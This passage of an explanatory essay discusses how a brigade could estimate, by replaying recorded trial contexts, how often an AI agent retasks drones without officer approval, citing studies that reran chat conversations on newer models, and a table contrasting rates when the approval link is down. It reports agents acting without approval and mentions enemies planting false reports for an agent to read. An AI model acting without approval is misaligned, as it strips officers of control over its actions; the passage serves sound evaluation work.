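The brigade can check its simulation the way Williams and colleagues checked theirs, which was to rerun GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compare the rates of misbehavior with those in real use. Their largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. If the brigade's agent acts without approval far more or less often in the simulation than it did in the trial, the simulation needs work before anyone uses it to predict something new.

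### What the officers would have done

An officer who saw the agent about to move drone 4 might have shouted across the tent. A replay can't reproduce that reaction, and a language model playing the officer would only produce a guess at it. This affects predictions of how much harm an action would do more than estimates of the agent's tendency to take it, since the agent has already sent the order by the time the officer reacts.

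The objection is stronger when testers use old contexts to judge a new model. By call 38, the officers have spent 37 calls responding to the old agent. With a more cautious agent, they might have grown impatient and typed "just do it", a message that appears in none of the recorded contexts.

Williams and colleagues had the same problem, because their new models continued conversations that users had held with older ones. They found that this mismatch caused less error than the simulated environment did. In early experiments, simulating several exchanges was not meaningfully better than simulating one. But their main results come from chats, and officers on a shift probably adapt to an agent more than occasional users adapt to a chatbot.

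A brigade could stop a replay after the changed action, show it to several officers who weren't at the trial, and ask each what they would do next. The officers would probably be calmer than they would be in the field, but their answers would at least give the testers a range of reactions to feed back to the agent.

### A trial may not resemble war

A rate from the trial applies to situations like those in the trial and may be less accurate for others. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) reran about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 on newer OpenAI models and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in recent ChatGPT use. The estimates were roughly right for ordinary chat. For the six categories most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The old conversations contained little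 work of that kind.

War would differ from an exercise at Fort Irwin at least as much. The enemy may jam the link for days, kill the duty officer or plant false reports for the agent to read. Testers can put some of these conditions into recorded contexts and resample, then combine the results. Suppose the agent goes ahead without approval at 2% of its opportunities when the link to the duty officer works and at 20% when it is down:

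| | Share of opportunities with the link down | Expected rate of unapproved retasking |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 10% | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% |
| War | 60% | 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.8% |

The agent's tendencies are the same in both rows, and only the mix of situations differs. A commander who saw only the 3.8% figure would be badly misled, so testers should report the rate for each condition separately. They can't learn from the record how often the link will fail in a war, or whether the agent will meet a situation that nobody thought to include.

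Recorded moments also can't show how often very rare failures occur. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, even though it draws on far more conversations than a brigade could record. For rarer behavior, OpenAI still relies on tests designed to provoke the failure.
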